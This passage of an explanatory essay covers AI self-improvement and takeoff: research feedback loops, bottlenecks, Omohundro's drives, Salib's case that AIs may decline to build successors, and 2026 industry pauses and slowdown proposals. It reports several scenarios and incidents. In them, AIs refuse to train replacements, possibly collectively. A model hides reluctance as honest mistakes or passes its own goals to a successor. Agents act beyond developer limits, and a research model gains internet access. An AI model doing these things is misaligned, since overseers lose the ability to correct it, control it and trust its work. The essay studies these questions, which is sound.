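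The return per point may also be rising. Slightly improving a very weak model does nothing for research, while a similar step between today's models can save researchers weeks. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to increase and don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. The Anthropic employees who later told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive were describing almost exactly the threshold rate, since one doubling per 4.5 points comes to about 12-fold over 16 points. But newer models have also gained points, and METR had good reason to treat such estimates as very weak evidence.

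### Growth spurts

AI might also speed up research for a while and then run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think today's agents find only the low-hanging fruit. Fast early progress is weak evidence of how many harder improvements remain, or whether the AI can find them.

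Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways in which such a spurt could end. First, it could reach a natural ceiling. If a piece of software already uses half the power of a chip, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Second, there could be a part of the process that AI doesn't improve. Suppose training has two stages that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI cuts one of them to a hundredth of that. The total falls only by about half, from 100 units to 50.5, and further work on the same stage would save almost nothing.

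They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI becomes much better at improving algorithms, because that work is easy to check, but improves more slowly at law, management or laboratory science. Only the skills that help with AI research matter for the feedback loop, so a takeoff in those skills could begin before any system was human-equivalent, and might not produce one for some time.

A wider loop runs through the economy. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the computers and data to make still better models. This can relieve a shortage of computing power, though it takes longer than changing software because somebody has to build the data centres. Construction may also meet resistance. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

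### Sandberg's list of bottlenecks

People worried about such obstacles well before they had data to test them. Sandberg listed seven, which Loosemore and Goertzel tried to answer in their 2011 essay.

| Possible bottleneck | Loosemore and Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| Slow economic growth; lack of investment | Once one AGI worked, companies and governments would compete to pay for more |
| Slow experiments | Faster minds could choose better experiments, run many at once and simulate others |
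| Complicated software | The people who built the first AGI would already have overcome this |
| Too little hardware | Engineers would make the software cheaper to run and build more machines |
| Limited bandwidth | AGIs could exchange information much faster than people can talk |
| Delays from the speed of light | These would hardly matter to a mind thinking 1,000 times as fast as a human |

The last two answers are good. A signal takes about a fifteenth of a second to reach the other side of the world. That would feel like just over a minute to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, and people work together with longer delays than that.

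They were also right that investors would pay, and the money arrived sooner than they expected. Chan and colleagues report that leading AI companies already spend a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. A lack of interest is therefore less likely to hold AI back, but spending also has less room to grow, because a company can't keep tripling its budget for long once that budget is a noticeable share of the economy.

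The answer on software is weaker now, because engineers can train a neural network without understanding the result. The answer on experiments assumes that a good enough thinker needs few of them, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't establish. Sandberg's two most serious bottlenecks, experiments and hardware, have turned out to be closely connected, since most AI experiments are programs that need hardware to run.

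### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case for doubt in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) places him among critics who think singularity arguments rely on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth. He points out that long periods of accelerating growth are rare, so anyone who predicts one needs strong evidence. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, and that physical limits eventually stop any improvement in hardware.

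One of his examples is the computer chip. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of research effort, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times over the same period. This implies an *r* of about 5, far above the threshold. The measure of effort includes spending on equipment as well as people, so the figure for labour alone would be lower. Even so, improvement can accelerate while ideas become harder to find, provided returns diminish slowly enough.

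Thorstad's objection about intelligence itself is harder to answer. In chess and several other fields, performance has improved by roughly equal steps each time computing power has multiplied by a fixed amount. If intelligence works the same way, with one step per doubling, a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency might produce a system only ten steps better. Ord makes the related point that the usual equation describes an explosion in efficiency or labour and does not directly describe how intelligent the systems become.

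If *r* is above 1, though, the steps would still come faster and faster, because each doubling would take less time than the last. They would also feed back into research, since a more intelligent system might find ideas that no number of weaker ones could. Chan and colleagues suggest that even a huge group of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Thorstad's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that intelligence would rise as much as *A*, but it doesn't show that intelligence would rise slowly.

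His strongest point is his request for evidence. The estimates of *r* come from periods when research effort grew moderately. A takeoff would multiply that effort by thousands within a few years, which nobody has observed in any field. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that the growth of effective computing power, which combines hardware and software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among people with strong forecasting records.

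### Knowledge or architecture?

Hanson doubted that a mind could improve very far by redesigning itself, because he thought its power came mostly from what it knew. He took this view partly from Lenat, who concluded after Eurisko that programs learned slowly because they knew so little. Lenat then spent decades having people enter common-sense facts into Cyc. If Hanson is right, an AI with a better architecture would still have to gather a vast amount of knowledge piece by piece, much of it from other people and organizations, so one project would find it hard to pull far ahead.

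Yudkowsky usually answered that chimpanzees and humans can live in the same world and learn very different things from it. Access to a library, for example, doesn't let a chimpanzee learn what a human could learn there. In 2017 he cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Within days it surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson replied that success at a single game was weak evidence about general intelligence. Go has a few fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate as much experience as it needs inside the computer.

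Language models partly support both views. A fairly simple design that learns from text has achieved far more than Cyc's hand-written facts, which counts against Lenat's method. But the models needed an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson's view would suggest. Some researchers go further and argue that most of what people call progress in algorithms is progress in choosing and preparing data.

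The disagreement matters for takeoff because software can change overnight, while knowledge about the world often takes longer to collect. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 there will be too little new internet text to sustain even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can keep improving by trying problems and checking their own answers. In biology, someone may have to wait for cells to grow. AI research is more like programming than biology, so a lack of knowledge probably hinders self-improvement there less than Hanson expected. But it could still stop an AI that had greatly improved its own algorithms from becoming equally good at everything else.

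### A leap without a feedback loop

Self-improvement could also play little part in a takeoff. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might be made safe, argues for this view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He doubts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and expects it to come instead from AI with a learning algorithm closer to the one in the human cortex, the outer part of the brain.

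Byrnes infers from the human brain that there is a fairly simple and very powerful learning method that researchers haven't yet found. People can master a field that nobody has mastered before, without millions of worked examples, and a brain uses about as much power as a dim light bulb. An AI built on this method might need far less computing power than today's models, and the world already has plenty of hardware to run copies of it.

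He thinks such an AI could look unimpressive until shortly before it became superhuman. He guesses that once it clearly mattered, researchers might need no more than about 30 person-years of further work, which a team of 100 could do in under four months. If so, the takeoff would be over before *r* made much difference, because most of the gain would come from a single discovery and the human effort to finish it. The AI might then improve itself too, but it would already be far above human level.

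The history of language models is a reason for doubt. The Transformer dates from 2017, and turning it into useful research assistants took years of larger training runs and many smaller improvements. Byrnes replies that this took so long because language models learn inefficiently and therefore need a great deal of data and computing. His argument is consistent, but it relies on an algorithm nobody has seen, and a brain's learning method may depend on more special-purpose machinery than he supposes.

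Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that a narrow AI, such as a language model, might discover a method that learns from very few examples and keeps updating its weights while it works, all in the course of trying to raise its benchmark scores. An AI well short of human equivalence would then have built a successor far more general than itself.

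## Would an AI choose to improve itself, and would it be allowed to?

An AI could have all the skills that self-improvement requires and never use them. Chalmers calls the obstacles that can leave such a capacity unused "defeaters". Some are situational, such as a war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, meaning that somebody doesn't want to go ahead or wants to stop it. Examples include a law against building superintelligence and an AI deciding that a successor would be against its interests.

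Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacles to an intelligence explosion are "motivational defeaters", where people or AI systems are not inclined to create more capable AI, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any. They could arise before human-level AI exists, just after, or much later, so people's motives matter as well as the AI's.

### Why most goals favour self-improvement

Omohundro (2008) gave the standard argument that AI systems would want to improve themselves, in a paper called *The Basic AI Drives*. "Want" needn't imply feelings here, only that the system acts as if it had a goal. The argument runs roughly as follows:

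1. The system takes whatever actions it expects to serve its goal best.
2. One possible action is to change its own software or hardware.
3. A change that makes it more effective keeps paying off for as long as it runs.
4. Whatever its goal is, the system therefore has a strong reason to look for such changes.

Even a modest goal can give an AI a reason to improve itself. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a robot that cares only about chess and would win more games forever if it found a better way to learn. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's recent book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, though not necessarily in ways people would like.

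A bad change also lasts, so an edit that subtly altered the robot's goal might leave it pursuing something other than chess for the rest of its existence. Omohundro therefore expected systems to study themselves closely and state their goals explicitly before editing anything. He allowed that a system might change its goals on purpose in a few cases. For example, it might adopt a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would harm it, and advertise this to deter attackers.

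Suppose an AI expects to work for 100 years and could double its output by changing itself. If the change also alters its goals, everything it does afterwards is worth nothing by its present standards.

| Choice | Chance of keeping its goals | Expected output, in years of present work |
|---|---|---|
| Never change | 100 per cent | 100 |
| Change now | 60 per cent | 120 |
| Study itself for 5 years, then change | 95 per cent | 185.5 |

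Changing at once is better than never changing, but waiting is much better than either. This ranking depends on what happens when the change goes wrong. If the altered system would actively undo the original's work, losing 100 years' output, then changing now yields only 80 years' output, and the AI would do better to leave itself alone.

### Why an AI might refrain

The law professor Peter Salib thinks the danger of self-improvement will usually outweigh the benefits for an AI. His paper *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) starts from the standard reasons for fearing advanced AI. A very capable system can have almost any goal, most goals give it reasons to acquire resources and protect itself, and nobody knows how to make sure its goals are the intended ones. He argues that these reasons apply equally to an AI considering building something more capable than itself.

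The obvious solution is for the AI to copy its own objective into the successor, but Salib gives two reasons why this might fail. First, the objective may refer to the system that has it. If a factory AI gets credit only for paper clips it makes, a successor with the same objective gets credit only for its own clips, so the two compete for steel.

His other reason is that training may not produce the goal that the objective describes. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. It learned to collect every key it could, and kept doing so even when there were twice as many keys as chests. Similarly, Salib's factory AI might have learned to value bending metal, because bending had always earned it a reward. A successor trained on the same objective might discover that casting is faster and come to value that instead. The original would regard this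 successor as a failure even though it made more paper clips.

Salib thinks self-editing would be no safer for an AI than building a successor, since retraining could change its goals in the same way. To prevent this, the AI would have to find its real goals among billions of weights and check that retraining had preserved them. Omohundro imagined a system that could write down its goals before it changed anything. A neural network that can't interpret its own weights can't do this reliably, which makes his warning more serious for today's designs than for the ones he had in mind.

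Salib then asks in what order an AI would acquire three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the danger, and controlling a successor's goals. Of the six possible orders, it has a reason to pause only in the three where it recognizes the danger before it can control a successor's goals. He thinks recognizing the danger is the easiest of the three abilities and controlling goals the hardest, so he predicts that progress will level off for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

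The prediction is doubtful for several reasons. An AI could create a successor without a guarantee if the odds were good enough, as the table shows. Some improvements also carry little risk to its goals. A faster way to multiply matrices gives the same answers as before, and Salib himself calls better hardware a relatively low-risk form of self-improvement. The ability to self-modify can also come before any evident goals to protect, as it did in programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edited parts of themselves. And the argument concerns what most AIs would do, but a takeoff might need only one that didn't mind the risk. Chalmers makes a similar point about a single AI that greatly values creating a better one, but adds that other AIs might stop it if it weren't the first of its kind.

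### An upload considering an edit

Omohundro's argument applies only loosely to uploads, because people don't have a single goal. An uploaded mathematician might want to finish a proof, stay married, and remain recognizably herself. An edit to her brain model that helped with the proof could damage the marriage, but she would still have some motive to try it. Omohundro notes that Americans were already spending about $8 billion a year on self-improvement. They do this without any guarantee that their values will stay the same.

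She wants to remain herself, so it might matter a great deal to her whether the edited system would be the same individual. Salib sets this question aside because his argument is about whether goals survive. If she thinks surviving means keeping her memories and character, she could accept a better memory but refuse a change of temperament. If she thinks it requires an unbroken stream of experience, she might refuse even a harmless edit that meant switching her off and starting an altered version.

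Yudkowsky's precaution of operating on a duplicate makes the problem worse. If the operation succeeds, the original woman is no smarter, and her smarter duplicate has an equal claim to her job, savings and husband. This fits Salib's argument about copies rather well, because many human desires are about the person who has them.

An upload also couldn't count on wanting to undo an edit that changed her goals. In a shorter version of his article, Salib points out that an altered system would want to keep its new goals. She could give an unedited copy of herself the power to restore her, but the more the edit increased her intelligence, the better she would be at persuading the copy not to.

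Refusing every edit wouldn't preserve her values either. Salib expects an emulation running very fast to become very different from the person it copied, because it would face different problems and find the physical world frustratingly slow. At 1,000 times human speed, she would live through a century in under 37 days. If her values are likely to drift anyway, a small, well-tested edit may not seem to add much risk.

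Most uploads might still refuse, but the owner of a thousand uploads would need only one volunteer, who could then be copied. Shulman's operators would look for such people. A typical upload's reluctance would therefore do little to prevent takeoff unless the law, or the owner's conscience, gave uploads the right to refuse.

### A model asked to train its replacement

A language model that trains its replacement gains nothing for itself unless the new model shares its goals. Good saw in 1962 that a selfish machine might object to this, and Salib's argument explains why an unselfish one might too. GPT-5.6 Sol helped OpenAI train Luna, but Luna is the smaller model, so this is weak evidence against Salib. Such models may also, so far as they have goals at all, mostly aim to do the task they are given, in which case they would have no reason to mind being replaced by another model that does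 the same.

One reply is that the model's motives hardly matter. The developer has ample reason to improve the model, chooses the task and pays for the computing power. The training program adjusts a network's weights whether or not the network would have chosen the change. If a model refused to help, the developer could retrain it or use a different one, and over time this would favour models that cooperate. On this view Omohundro's argument applies to the developer, because a better model will usually help it get whatever it wants.

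The reply is convincing for work that people can check. If a model did a bad job of speeding up training code, the developer would see it in the timing test. The reply is less convincing for choosing research directions or judging an ambiguous result, where an engineer may not be able to tell reluctance from an honest mistake. A model with goals of its own might also try to pass them on to the model it was training. A model's motives therefore matter more as people hand over more of the research.

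Replacing one reluctant AI with another would also be harder if they all objected. Salib argues that AIs could resist self-improvement collectively, citing research that suggests they can solve cooperation problems more easily than people can. Copies of a single model might not need to cooperate. They have the same weights, so whatever made one refuse would probably make the rest refuse too.

### What people still control

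To build a more capable successor, today's AI systems need chips, electricity, training data, and permission to start a training run and keep it going, all of which companies control. This control gives less protection against an agent rewriting its own scaffold, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, because even a small laboratory could afford to let it do so. Training a leading model can occupy a data centre for months, so a company can prevent it by not starting the run.

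Omohundro thought it was hopeless to try to keep AIs from improving themselves, because a capable system would treat every barrier as a problem to solve. In 2026, some AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set, which makes this worry harder to dismiss. But getting past a barrier doesn't show that an AI could take over a data centre unnoticed for three months.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on whether people could slow the process down. Its 1,171 signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. *Pacing the Frontier* warned that automated research might accelerate AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, since they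 don't yet exist, but it didn't ask for a pause.

OpenAI made its first pause public on 18 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an incident with an unreleased model. The next day, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the moment to a caution flag in a motor race, but noted that no formal agreement required anyone to slow down.

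On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination, and international cooperation. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Eight days later, OpenAI paused again after another of its research models gained limited internet access.

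| Pause | What stopped | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks; its largest planned run until 28 August | Ended |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Ended after 11 days |
| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pre-training of its next flagship model | Still in force |

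The August details come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The public didn't learn that the second pause had ended until three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the end of the pause on 23 October, and that it had repaired flaws in its defences and cut off internet access during frontier training. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

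Anthropic's delay is different because no incident prompted it. According to UA.News's *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that the company wanted stronger safeguards before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the lost time. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

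### Proposals to slow the feedback loop

Amodei announced the delay in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he asks for federal law. One of its five principles would limit how fast AI improves itself. According to UA.News' fuller Chinese version, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. Companies also couldn't use any new model for capabilities research during its first 14 days, with exceptions for safety work. Amodei compares these limits to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

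The proposal would directly lengthen what Ord calls the generation time. In the earlier example, *r* is 1.2, the first doubling of software quality takes six months, and ten doublings take 2.9 years. If each doubling required one new model and a 90-day wait, the ten would take about 5.4 years. This probably overestimates the delay, because the previous model could continue research during the wait. Still, the rule would set a minimum length for each round, however clever the models became.

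On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to prove its safeguards worked at one level before moving to the next. OpenAI suggests measuring these levels by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word fragment a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8, and better models score lower. Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so a regulator couldn't yet use it to compare them. OpenAI also didn't explain what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

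None of this was law by early December. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that in the 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress had passed nothing. Meanwhile, thezvi notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI released new versions of Astra and Sol in November.

### Slowing down while rivals continue

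People can still interrupt the process. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused important training that they had the money and chips to continue, so at present a takeoff through larger trained models needs human consent. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI used its eleven days to repair its security rather than to decide whether AI should go on improving AI.

A longer pause by one company might do little to slow the field. During a six-week pause, a rival progressing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, as METR estimated for Anthropic, would make more than 11 weeks of progress at the old pace. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Chalmers heard the same argument years earlier from cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the American government wouldn't prevent advanced AI, because that would make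 a foreign power more likely to build it first.

Salib expects a rational AI to stop improving itself if it recognizes the danger and can't control its successor's goals. AI developers are already in that position, and they have mostly continued development. He blames competition and hopes that AIs would cooperate better. But an AI working for one of those companies would face the same competition, and its developer could overrule it.

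An agreement among the companies to slow down might count as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. A statute would avoid this problem, but the industry is divided over having one. The investor David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the costs of compliance and small ones can't. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, also rejects a slowdown. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that the plan is regulatory capture, because he thinks capture usually happens slowly and in private. Amodei says the rules should cover only companies at or near the frontier, but leaves regulators to decide where the frontier begins.

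Any such threshold would also need regular revision. If software efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. A government might then have to supervise hundreds of companies instead of a handful.
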